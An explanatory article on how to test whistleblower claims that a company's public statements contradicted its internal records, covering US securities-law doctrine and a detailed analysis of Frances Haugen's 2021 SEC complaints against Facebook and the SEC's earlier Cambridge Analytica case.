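# When Insiders Show That a Company Said One Thing and Knew Another: From the Facebook Complaints to AI Laboratories

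## What has to be shown to prove that a company misled people

A whistleblower is someone, usually a current or former employee, who discloses conduct inside an organisation that they believe is unlawful, dangerous or dishonest. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, filed eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces the laws against misleading investors. The complaints covered subjects from teenagers' mental health to human trafficking, but in each she alleged that Facebook had told investors and the public one thing while its own records indicated another. People in or close to AI companies, especially OpenAI, have since made the same kind of allegation.

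An allegation that a company said one thing and knew another seems unusually easy to check. Anyone who has both the statement and the record of what the company knew can compare them, without proving that the company hurt anyone or predicting the future. How easy it is in practice depends on what else the complainant must prove. US courts have answered that question in some detail, mostly in disputes over shares.

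### Three kinds of allegation

An insider who alleges that a company's product or conduct injured people is making a harm claim. The insider needs evidence that people were injured and that the product or conduct was the cause, meaning that they would have fared better without it. Companies seldom run the experiment that would settle this, and outsiders usually lack the data. A survey in which users report that a product made them feel worse is some evidence, though strictly it is evidence of what users believe about the cause.

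A risk warning is an insider's judgement that future harm is likely, and no present record can confirm it. An engineer may have evidence of failed tests or an unfunded safety plan, which helps show whether the judgement is reasonable, but ten years can pass without harm even after a reasonable warning. Colleagues with the same expertise and documents often disagree with the judgement.

A gap claim is an allegation that a company said something different from what it knew at the time. The evidence is a dated statement and a dated internal record, and both already exist when the insider complains.

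One leaked document can serve all three purposes. A study of injuries among users may be evidence of harm, grounds for a warning, and half of a gap claim, though the quality of the study matters less for the gap claim than for the other two. An internal study proves what its authors reported to the company, but not that they were right, since the sample may have been small or a later study may have reversed the finding. A headline that a company "knew" its product was harmful is often based on the fact that some employees had reached that conclusion and written it down.

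### Five questions for a gap claim

A contrast between two documents can look damning and still come to nothing. Five questions test it:

1. What exactly did the company say, and when?
2. What internal record existed by that date?
3. Do the statement and the record concern the same thing, measured in the same way?
4. Did the person who made the statement know of the record?
5. Did the difference matter to the audience?

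The company's exact words matter because a paraphrase can make a claim stronger than it was. "We aim to review every report" can become "we review every report", and the original may have been a promise, which raises different problems from a statement of fact. Dates matter because a record written in June does not by itself show what the company knew in March. If the company repeats its March statement in July, however, it makes a new statement when it already has the June record.

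An outsider is probably most likely to go wrong in judging whether two figures are comparable. In its account of Haugen's complaints, the legal and policy site Just Security found the detailed figures on hate speech hard to compare, chiefly because executives had framed the matter differently from the internal researchers. Two percentages with different denominators can be far apart even when both are accurate.

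An invented case shows how the questions work. A company makes nine models of cycle helmet. On 1 March its chief executive tells investors that all nine passed the company's impact test at six metres per second. A laboratory report dated 10 February records that two of them failed that test, and her reply thanking the engineers for the report is on file. The gap claim succeeds even though no cyclist has been hurt, because her statement and the report concern the same test at the same speed, the report came first, she had read it, and investors in a helmet company would care about the failures.

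Now suppose all nine models did pass, and a cyclist wearing one suffers a brain injury in a collision at twice the tested speed. Her lawyers may be able to show that a better design would have prevented the injury. There is still no gap between what the company said and what it knew, because it claimed only what its tests had found.

### The antifraud rule and whom it binds

The central US provision is Rule 10b-5, which applies only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". It has three parts. The first and third forbid schemes to defraud and practices that operate as a fraud. Claims that a company said one thing and knew another mostly rest on the second, which makes it unlawful "to make any untrue statement of a material fact" or to omit a material fact needed to keep other statements from being misleading.

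The SEC can enforce the rule, and courts also allow investors to sue under it. Private investors must prove that they relied on the misstatement and that it caused them a financial loss, while the SEC doesn't have to prove either. A gap claim in a private suit therefore has some of the difficulty of a harm claim, though the investor must prove the cause of a financial loss rather than an injury. The investor has to show that the share price fell because the truth came out and not because the whole market fell that week.

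The rule applies to private companies as well as those on a stock exchange, because it covers "any person" and "any security", and a private company's shares, options and notes are securities. A start-up can therefore break the rule by misleading a venture fund in a funding round, or employees who are buying or selling its stock. In practice, such a claim is often harder to bring. A private company does not file the annual and quarterly reports that contain the statement at issue in most securities cases, and it usually informs its investors in confidence. A blog post or an answer to a legislator may be public and precise, but the complainant must then connect it to a sale of securities. A misleading report to the company's own board may have no such connection.

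Statements to users fall under consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the states have similar statutes. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The Commission does not have to prove intent or show that anyone traded a security, so a false claim on a product page can break the law even if no investor saw it.

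### Half-truths and silence

Rule 10b-5 is more lenient toward a company that kept quiet about something alarming it knew than toward one that spoke but left something out, although most people would consider the silence the plainest case of dishonesty. The Supreme Court considered this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie had a subsidiary that stored liquids in bulk, including a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization adopted a cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020, and this oil far exceeded it. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. An investor sued, arguing that a separate SEC regulation,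 Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this sort.

The Court held unanimously that a breach of that duty was not enough by itself. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths, which are accurate as far as they go but mislead because of what they omit. It does not cover pure omissions, where the speaker has said nothing on the matter. In the opinion's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he tells them nothing.

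An insider who uncovers a troubling study must therefore find something the company said that the study undercuts. Without such a statement, even a very damaging study can't support a claim that the company said one thing and knew another. The Supreme Court left the SEC free to punish breaches of its own disclosure regulations, and it did not decide whether Rule 10b-5(a) and (c) cover pure omissions. But Item 303 of those regulations applies to companies that file periodic reports, so a private company that stays silent is less exposed to it.

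### Facts, opinions and puffery

Companies often protect themselves by writing "we believe". In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the Supreme Court decided how much protection those words give. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had said in the registration statement for a share offering (the filing that contains the prospectus) that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement was false.

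The Court reasoned that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. That is a statement of fact, and it is false if a rival released a sharper set last month, even if she had not heard of it. If she instead says she believes they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is true.

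A statement of opinion can lose this protection in two ways. First, it asserts that the speaker holds the opinion, so it is false if she does not. Second, readers may take an opinion to imply something about its basis, and the Court said that "literal accuracy is not enough". An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will expect that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry and was not contradicting its lawyers' advice. If the company omits that its lawyers had advised the contrary, the sentence can mislead even if the executives sincerely believed it.

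A single leaked memo that contradicts a company's stated opinion will often not meet this standard. The Court imagined a company that obtained approval from six senior lawyers and did not mention that a junior one had doubts. Its opinion would not be misleading even if the junior lawyer proved right, because investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion. The surrounding text also matters, including hedges and disclaimers, as does the opinion's precision. A stated belief that there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse implies more checking than a belief that there are enough to meet demand. A complainant therefore needs to know what other information the company had, which a leak may not reveal.

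A footnote in the judgment addresses statements that the speaker thinks are false but that turn out to be true. Suppose the helmet company's laboratory used a test rig that was out of calibration, and the two "failed" models were sound. The chief executive trusts the report but tells investors she believes all nine models will protect a rider at six metres per second. Most people would call this lying, but she misstated nothing about the helmets, and the Court's view was that the law imposes no liability for it. Showing that an executive didn't believe what she said may therefore not be enough to prove the legal offence, which can also require evidence that the internal study was correct.

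*Omnicare* arose under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements and does not require buyers to prove intent. *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (Bloomberg Law, 2016) described lower courts struggling over whether the same test applies to Rule 10b-5. In 2017, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where much of the technology industry is based, decided that it does.

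Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for a court to treat as a factual statement, such as "Safety is at the heart of everything we do". The Supreme Court contrasted "mere puffery" with "a determinate, verifiable statement". An outsider would draw roughly the same line for practical reasons, because nobody can check a sentence with no definite content against internal records. A somewhat perverse result is that a company can largely avoid claims that it said one thing and knew another by publishing sentiments instead of exact figures.

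### Materiality and state of mind

A false statement breaks the rule only if it is material. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court held that materiality requires a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would seem important to a reasonable shareholder. The Court rejected a test that covered any fact a shareholder "might" consider important. That case concerned a shareholder vote, and the Court applied the same standard to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Under *Basic*, when an event may or may not happen, courts weigh both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would be large enough.

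Companies often argue that investors already had the information from elsewhere. In the early 1990s, a trial judge found that International Paper's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote, was misleading in its arguments against a shareholder proposal. In the appeal, reported as *985 F.2d 1190*, the company argued that the statement was not misleading given the "total mix" of information available to shareholders. Any large company whose critics have been in the newspapers for years can make the same argument.

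The test also measures importance to investors, whose interests can differ from other people's. A very large company might hide a fact that parents would care about a great deal but that would barely affect its revenue. The complainant then has to explain why shareholders would care, for instance because users would leave or regulators would step in.

The remaining element is scienter, the state of mind that securities fraud requires. Justice Ginsburg defined its core in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007) as the intention "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Recklessness is usually enough too. *Supreme Court Talks About Recklessness Being Tantamount to Scienter* (Hamilton, 2007) points to a footnote in *Tellabs* where the Court noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness, though they disagreed about how reckless a defendant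 must be. The Supreme Court itself had never decided whether recklessness was enough.

*Tellabs* was about how much a private investor must set out at the start of a case, before gaining access to the company's files. A 1995 statute requires the investor to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Securities Fraud* (2007) that this inference must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, not merely plausible.

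Innocent explanations are easy to find in gap claims. The laboratory report may never have gone further than the head of engineering, or the executive may have read it and thought the result was preliminary. In the helmet example, her reply to the engineers rules out the first explanation and weakens the second. Without that email, the investors' case would be much weaker, even though the statement would still contradict the report. A court will want to know who received a study, so an insider who copies the study without its distribution list leaves out important evidence.

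In some cases, the SEC has to prove only negligence. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that this is enough under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales of securities. A company can therefore be found to have misled investors without a finding that anyone lied.

### The SEC's whistleblower programme

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. A person who gives the SEC original information, meaning information it did not already have from another source, can receive an award if successful enforcement follows. Section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act sets the award at 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, where the sanctions exceed $1 million. The SEC must, with limited exceptions, keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, and whistleblowers can file anonymously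 through a lawyer.

The Act also bars employers from retaliating against whistleblowers. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not cover an employee who complains only to a manager or a journalist. According to Just Security, whistleblowers' complaints had led to $2.7 billion in sanctions and $500 million in awards by 2020.

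US securities law offers whistleblowers confidentiality, awards and protection from dismissal, which gives insiders strong reasons to write about investors even when their own concern is something else. US whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and much of what troubles people inside technology companies is lawful. A complaint that a product is bad for children, or that a research programme is dangerous, does not describe a securities violation, but it may qualify if it says that the company misdescribed the product or programme to its shareholders. The Federal Trade Commission Act has no comparable award scheme, so an insider may receive an award for reporting a false statement as a deception of investors, but not for reporting it under that Act as a deception of users.

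An insider's choice to allege a gap between what a company said and what it knew is therefore weak evidence that the gap was the insider's strongest point or main concern, since the insider may have chosen it only because a statute covered it.

The SEC's response to a complaint can also be hard to interpret. According to Just Security, the SEC must review what a whistleblower submits, but it can decide whether to investigate and how long to take, and it can pass the material to the Justice Department or state attorneys general. It generally does not disclose its inquiries while they are under way, so years of public silence could mean that it is still investigating, has dropped the matter, or never pursued it very far.

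## Haugen's eight complaints to the SEC about Facebook

Facebook recruited Frances Haugen, a data scientist, in 2019. She had a degree in computer engineering and a Harvard MBA, and had worked at companies including Google and Pinterest. In the television interview that made her name public, CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said she had taken the job on condition that she could work against misinformation, because she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories. Facebook put her in Civic Integrity, the team that dealt with risks to elections. The company dissolved the team after the 2020 US election and, by its own account, moved the work to other units. Haugen said she then stopped trusting Facebook to spend what safety required.

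Before Haugen left Facebook in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, along with posts from an employee message board. She wanted enough material that nobody could question whether it was real.

Her lawyers came from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit founded by John Tye, a former State Department official. In an interview for The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), Tye said his first piece of advice was to file with the SEC. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to be adversarial toward the company. He argued that filing would protect her against retaliation, and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to take enforcement action. Both arguments would hold even if Facebook had wronged other people more than its investors. Her opening testimony to the Senate on 5 October, quoted in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures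 with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021), began by claiming that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy and much more".

The Wall Street Journal published its first stories based on the documents in September 2021, and Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints that month. On 3 October Haugen appeared on CBS's *60 Minutes*. CBS published the complaints, which it had obtained from a congressional source. The lawyers treated Facebook's testimony to Congress, online posts and press comments as statements to investors, along with its SEC filings. That was easier to argue for a company whose shares traded every day than it would be for a private one. Tye told *60 Minutes* that a listed company must not lie to investors "or even withhold material information". That goes further than Rule 10b-5(b), because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that silence alone does not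 breach the rule.

Facebook spokeswoman Lena Pietsch questioned Haugen's standing, saying that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question (Fortune, 2021). These points would count heavily against a risk warning, but they count for less against a comparison of documents that Facebook's own staff wrote. Still, an employee who never met with the top executives is poorly placed to say which reports they had read. Pietsch also said that *60 Minutes* had used "select company materials to tell a misleading story", according to Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'* (2021). Outsiders could not rule that out, because Haugen had chosen what to copy and only Facebook held the rest.

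### The eight allegations and Facebook's replies

The table draws on accounts in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* and Just Security, which both quoted from the filings. The replies are those Facebook gave to the press or to Congress at the time.

| Subject | What Facebook said publicly | What the internal record held | Facebook's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' health | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress he did not believe the platform harmed children | 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said the same of eating issues; "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls" | On 11 of 12 issues, girls who struggled said Instagram made things better rather than worse |
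| The 2020 election and 6 January | Facebook removes content that incites violence and works to reduce incentives to share misinformation | Facebook acted on as little as 1% of violent speech; a test account that followed mainstream conservative pages got conspiracy recommendations after two days | It banned hundreds of militarised movements and removed the original Stop the Steal group; responsibility lies with those who broke the law |
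| Ethnic violence abroad | Facebook brings "the world closer together" and is taking corrective action after Myanmar | It had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers, so it never flagged much anti-Muslim content; its action rate on hate speech in Afghanistan was "worryingly low" | It has invested heavily, and no research has identified an exact solution |
| Cross-check | Facebook removes content that breaks its rules "regardless of who posted it" | Facebook reviewed less than 10% of the content that the programme covered | The programme adds a step so that Facebook can enforce its policies accurately |
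| Ranking by "meaningful social interactions" | The 2018 change put friends and family first and reduced divisive content | Links that drew more negative comments were likelier to get more traffic; staff projected that dropping the metric would cut misinformation by 30–50% | The change promotes conversation between family and friends; US polarisation began growing long before Facebook |
| Human trafficking | Facebook does not allow trafficking and takes down content that breaks its rules | The platform "enables all three stages of the human exploitation lifecycle" | Facebook has policies against sex trafficking |
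| Users and advertising reach | Overall user numbers were growing; an estimated 5–10% of accounts were duplicates | Teenagers and young adults in richer countries were using Facebook less; advertising figures counted one person's several accounts as several people | CBS News printed none |
| Hate speech | Facebook finds over 90% of the hate speech it removes before users report it | Facebook acts on "as little as 3-5% of hate" | Hate speech is 0.05% of what users see, down by about half in three quarters |

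Most of Facebook's replies in the table defend its conduct or describe its efforts, and few dispute that the quoted documents exist or that employees wrote those words. Silicon Republic's *8 SEC complaints filed by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) nevertheless described Facebook as denying or contesting every claim.

### Teenagers: a stated belief against a survey

Zuckerberg testified on 25 March 2021 at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, published as House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2021). In CBS's account, he said in answer to a question that he did not believe his platform harmed children. Sherry (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*, left out "believe" and described him as telling Congress that Facebook does not harm children. That would be a statement of fact, which is much easier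 to attack.

He also said at the hearing that research the company had seen found that "using social apps to connect with other people can have positive mental-health benefits" (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

The internal research came well before these statements. Facebook's researchers shared one slide deck with colleagues in October 2019 and another in November 2019. The company published both with its own comments in September 2021. Its comments on the November study, in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, explain how the survey worked. Each respondent answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether they had experienced particular difficulties, on Instagram or elsewhere, in the past 30 days. Those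 who said yes to at least one got a follow-up survey about one of the difficulties they had reported. Facebook asked only in this follow-up whether Instagram had made the difficulty better, made it worse or had no impact.

This left fewer than 150 teenage girls, across six countries, who answered questions about body image, so "1 in 3 teen girls" refers to fewer than 50 people. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, and this sample was not random. Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered questions about suicide and self-injury.

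The complaint's percentages also apply to a narrower group than its wording suggests. As Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021) gave more of the results on the company's behalf in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Every figure below is a share of the teenage girls who had already reported the problem. The 13.5 per cent comes from the complaint and is consistent with the share left over from Raychoudhury's figures.

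| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13.5% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about a third |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

"13.5% of teen girls on Instagram" should almost certainly read "13.5% of the girls who said they had such thoughts". That is still a serious finding about a vulnerable group, but it applies to far fewer girls.

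Another figure in the press had a similar problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that 13 per cent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6 per cent of American ones, traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram. These figures came from the October 2019 study, which surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, and were based on 16 people, or about 0.6 per cent of the sample. Facebook explained in its notes on the study's slides that the chart left out everyone who reported no problems or said none of their problems had started on Instagram.

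Outside researchers had a more basic objection, which was that the research relied on teenagers' own opinions. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, said in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021) that most teenagers say yes if asked whether social media harms them. Her own study of 2,100 young people found almost no link between their use of technology and measures of distress. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, had asked a nationally representative sample of teenagers about using social media when depressed, stressed or anxious, and 43 per cent said it usually made them feel better while 17 per cent said worse. But Rideout thought that a small group of severely depressed teenagers felt larger effects, both good and bad.

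These are strong objections to the claim that Facebook's research proved harm, but they also apply to Facebook's reply. The "11 of 12" figure comes from the same small, self-selected groups giving the same kind of opinion, so it can't show that Instagram helped girls. The reply also doesn't rule out harm to some girls. If 38 per cent of girls with suicidal thoughts felt that Instagram helped and 13.5 per cent felt that it made things worse, a substantial minority still reported being hurt. Whether that contradicts Zuckerberg depends on whether "harms children" means harming some children or harming children on balance.

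His answer is hard to prove false because he stated it as a belief. Under *Omnicare*, it would be false if he did not hold the belief, or misleading if he left out facts that undercut its basis. Someone who had read both decks and the outside research could honestly have concluded that Instagram did more good than harm. Anyone challenging his answer would also have to show that the findings had reached him. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a review of the leaked youth studies, describes a project that Facebook and Instagram introduced in November 2019 to make like counts less visible and ease teenagers' stress and anxiety. The project is evidence that product managers accepted that a feature could distress teenagers, but it doesn't establish what the chief executive believed 16 months later.

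His remark about research seems easier to challenge as misleading. A listener would probably assume that the research the company had seen was broadly reassuring, and would not guess that its own staff had written a slide headed "We make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". The remark therefore looks like a half-truth, even if the slide was poor science. In its defence, Facebook said it had publicly discussed the good and bad effects of social media for more than a decade. Its notes on the slide decks also called the slide's causal wording "myopic", but Facebook wrote those notes after the leak, so they are weak evidence of how executives read the research at the time.

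### Cross-check: a universal claim against a list of exceptions

Facebook's Cross-check programme, or XCheck, gave high-profile accounts special handling. According to Just Security, Zuckerberg and others consistently claimed that Facebook applied its rules fairly and made no exceptions for politicians. The most specific of these claims was a promise that "when we identify or learn of content that violates our policies", Facebook removes it regardless of who posted it.

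According to an internal report, Facebook shielded accounts in the programme from most of its enforcement measures in 2020. The report states that, for a small group of users, "we are not enforcing our policies and standards", and that Facebook was reviewing less than 10 per cent of the content concerned. The programme covered nearly a million people, pages and other entities. In one case a prominent influencer posted revenge porn, and the video drew 56 million views before Facebook took it down.

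The statement and the record both concern whether the rules apply to everyone. A claim to treat everyone alike is wrong if the company has decided to treat some people differently, and the report plainly describes such a group. Showing this requires no survey or theory of cause, and the exact percentage hardly matters. Much of the unreviewed 90 per cent may have been harmless, so "less than 10 per cent reviewed" does not mean that Facebook ignored nine violations in ten.

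Facebook has a narrow defense that its statement was literally true. It promised to remove violations that it had identified, and perhaps it had not identified violations in posts that it had arranged not to review. The statement would still be a clear half-truth, since listeners would take it to mean that famous users got no special treatment. The defense also fails for accounts that Facebook had whitelisted, meaning exempted from enforcement.

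Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the company had designed the system "to create an additional step" for content that might need more understanding. That purpose is sensible, since wrongly deleting a head of state's post would be embarrassing, but his statement does not dispute the report's account of how the programme ran. The complainant mainly still needs the date of each public claim and evidence that the speaker, or whoever briefed the speaker, knew by then how the programme worked.

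### Hate speech: three accurate percentages

Facebook gave a figure of over 90 per cent for hate speech in its transparency reports, and Zuckerberg used 94 per cent in testimony to Congress. One internal study put the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on at about 2 per cent. Another document said that Facebook was deleting less than 5 per cent and called this "an optimistic estimate". A 2021 study put it at "as little as 3-5%".

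These figures can all be right. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, and Facebook removes 50 and leaves 950 up. Its software finds 47 of the 50 before any user reports them, and users report the other three first. The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Facebook found first, is 47 out of 50, or 94 per cent. The removal rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent.

On the night of the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, gave a third figure, saying that the prevalence of hate speech was 0.05 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all views that are views of hate speech, not the share of posts that contain it. If the 950 remaining posts get 50,000 views out of a total of 100 million, prevalence is 0.05 per cent, or five views in every 10,000.

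A reader cannot work out the removal rate from the proactive rate and the prevalence. In the table, the first company removes a twentieth of all hate speech and the second removes half, yet both would publish the same proactive rate and prevalence.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts published | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Posts removed | 50 | 950 |
| Removed posts that the company found first | 47 | 893 |
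| Posts left up | 950 | 950 |
| Views of those posts, out of 100 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Proactive rate** | 94% | 94% |
| **Prevalence** | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **Removal rate** | 5% | 50% |

Unlike the published figures, the internal estimates therefore accounted for hate speech that Facebook had not found. They were rough, because staff could not count what they had not found and had to estimate the total. But the 2 per cent study also predicted that removing more than 10 to 20 per cent of hate speech would be very difficult in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three, most hate speech would still have stayed up.

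Whether Facebook stated a falsehood depends on the exact words. The 94 per cent figure is accurate as the share of removed hate speech posts that Facebook found first. Just Security summarised Zuckerberg's testimony as a claim that Facebook removed some 94 per cent of hate speech. If he said that, the figure was about 20 times too high, but it was correct if he specified that he meant the hate speech Facebook took down.

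The safer charge is that Facebook told a half-truth. Many people who hear "94 per cent" in a discussion of how well Facebook deals with hate speech will assume it measures how much Facebook catches, and the company had estimates that would have corrected them. Facebook can answer that it labelled the figure properly and also published prevalence, which is the better guide to what users experience. That is a reasonable argument about which number matters most, but it is less persuasive where Facebook used the proactive rate as evidence that it had the problem under control. It did so before its 2021 annual meeting, when shareholders proposed an evaluation of how the company responded to false and divisive content. Facebook opposed the proposal as "unnecessary", citing its proactive rate among other things. It was then addressing investors directly, about a vote, with a figure that does not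 measure how much hate speech it removed.

### The other five complaints

The complaint about users and advertising is closest to an ordinary securities case, because it concerns sales figures. Haugen's lawyers alleged that "Facebook overcharged advertisers on a vast scale", as quoted in Marketing Brew's *Facebook whistleblower says company has overcharged advertisers* (2021). Facebook sold some campaigns with a guaranteed reach, but it counted accounts, and one person can have several. An employee noticed the problem and worked through an example in an internal document. In the example, an advertiser targets a million accounts with a guarantee of 90 per cent, and Facebook delivers the advertisement to 900,000 accounts that belong to only 800,000 people. Facebook would meet the guarantee if it counted accounts, but it would fall short by 100,000 if it counted people. The employee asked whether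 this would break the contract.

Investors may have had less reason than advertisers to complain about duplicate accounts, because Facebook had already published its estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of accounts were duplicates. Its staff calculated that most broadly targeted campaigns would lose 5 to 8 per cent of their audience if it counted people properly, and a careful shareholder could have guessed roughly that figure. The decline in young users was harder to see. The Week's *How Facebook is allegedly 'mischaracterizing its growth' to investors*, summarising reporting by Bloomberg, described it as "almost invisible to outsiders" because Facebook's growth elsewhere masked it.

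Much of what Facebook had said about its 2018 ranking change described a goal of putting friends and family first. The company restated that goal in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, and bad results do not prove that it was insincere. Variety reported that Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook promotes angry content for profit "deeply illogical". But in a 2021 investor document Facebook went beyond that goal and said it had made the change "to try to minimize the amount of divisive content that people see". By then its researchers had concluded that the metric was leading publishers to post more divisive material. One Polish political party had told Facebook that it had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent to keep up engagement.

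The trafficking complaint combines two allegations. The first contrasts Facebook's statements with its internal records. Facebook said that it did not allow trafficking and took down content that broke its rules, while its investigators found that it was "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity". The lawyers also alleged that Facebook had not told the SEC or investors about the problem or about Apple's threat to remove Facebook's apps from its store. This second allegation describes a pure omission, unless leaving out that information made something Facebook had said misleading.

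Facebook's stated aim of bringing "the world closer together" is clearly puffery, so the complaint about ethnic violence has to rely on narrower statements, such as Facebook's assurance that it was taking the right corrective action after the violence in Myanmar. Facebook also admitted in a 2018 blog post that it had not done enough there, which makes it harder to argue that it concealed the problem in the period before the post.

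In the cover letter to the complaint about 6 January, quoted by NZ Herald, Haugen alleged that Facebook "failed to deploy internally recommended or lasting countermeasures". Facebook replied that it had more than 40 teams on the election, that the measures it needed had stayed in place through February, and that it was wrong to blame the riot on the withdrawal of measures. The last point answers the claim that Facebook contributed to harm. A narrower claim is that Facebook's public statements differed from what it knew. Facebook said it removed content inciting violence, while its staff estimated in 2021 that it acted on about 0.6 per cent of violence and incitement.

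### Why investors would care

Haugen's lawyers had to explain why any of this was material to investors, and in the complaint about teenagers they gave three reasons. Parents and teenagers who learned the truth would use the products less, which would reduce advertising revenue and investors' returns. Some shareholders would refuse to own the stock on ethical grounds. And regulators might respond to evidence of harm to children with rules that reduced profits.

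The argument about lost users is the most conventional, since Facebook's income depends on how many people look at advertisements. But it assumes that users would leave if they knew, and they might not. Facebook could also answer that it had long discussed the downsides openly, so investors already knew. The argument about regulation fits the *Basic* test for uncertain events, because a law restricting how Instagram treats minors might be unlikely in any one year but very expensive if it came. The ethical argument looks weakest, because some investors' objections do not show what a reasonable shareholder would consider important.

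In *Facebook whistleblower claims may not amount to securities fraud*, Howard Fischer, a partner at the law firm Moses & Singer, accepted that the allegations might be troubling and of great social concern, but questioned whether they amounted to securities fraud.

### The complaints of February 2022

Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints in February 2022, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta. Zakrzewski (2022) first reported them, from redacted copies, in the Washington Post article *Frances Haugen's lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors about covid and climate*. The complaints drew on the same documents and again alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions in statements to investors".

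One complaint concerned climate change. According to Gizmodo's *The Facebook Whistleblower's New SEC Complaints Hit Meta in the Money Bags*, the lawyers alleged that executives had spoken in lofty terms about their commitment to the issue while the company had no coherent policy on climate misinformation until 2021. Such language is a poor basis for a claim, for the same reason that "the world closer together" is. The other complaint, on COVID-19, was more specific. The lawyers alleged that harmful material had spread further than executives admitted in public, and they cited an internal survey in which about one in three US users reported seeing misleading content about the virus and voting. To show materiality, they repeated the ethical argument that "some investors simply will not want to invest" in such a company.

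The Washington Post's *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate* reported that legal experts called the filings a "creative" way to hold the company accountable. Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen files more complaints with SEC* called the legal theory novel but noted that several other SEC whistleblowers had used it in recent years. Gizmodo suggested that the approach appealed because the First Amendment protects much of what a platform chooses to carry, whereas securities law covers what the company tells its shareholders.

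The survey figure in the COVID-19 complaint needs the same care as the hate-speech figures, because a share of users is not a share of views. If misleading posts make up 0.05 per cent of what people see, spread evenly, and a typical user views 800 items a month, about a third of users would see at least one in that month. An executive could then accurately say that such content was very rare, even if a third of users correctly reported having seen it.

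## How courts and regulators tested the claims against Facebook

### The Cambridge Analytica precedent

Two years before Haugen filed her complaints, the SEC penalised Facebook for misleading investors about a misuse of user data that it already knew about. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had paid an academic researcher in 2014 and 2015 to collect Facebook users' data and turn it into personality scores for about 30 million Americans. The researcher also gave the firm names, birthdays and page likes, which broke Facebook's rules. The SEC alleged, in *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), that Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015. For more than two years afterwards, Facebook kept telling investors that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". When reporters investigated, it told them it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Its shares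 fell when it disclosed the episode in March 2018.

The SEC's case was unusually clear. After Facebook discovered that the problem had already occurred, it kept repeating a sentence that said such a problem "may" occur. The word was accurate as a forecast, but many readers would take it to mean that nothing of the kind had happened yet.

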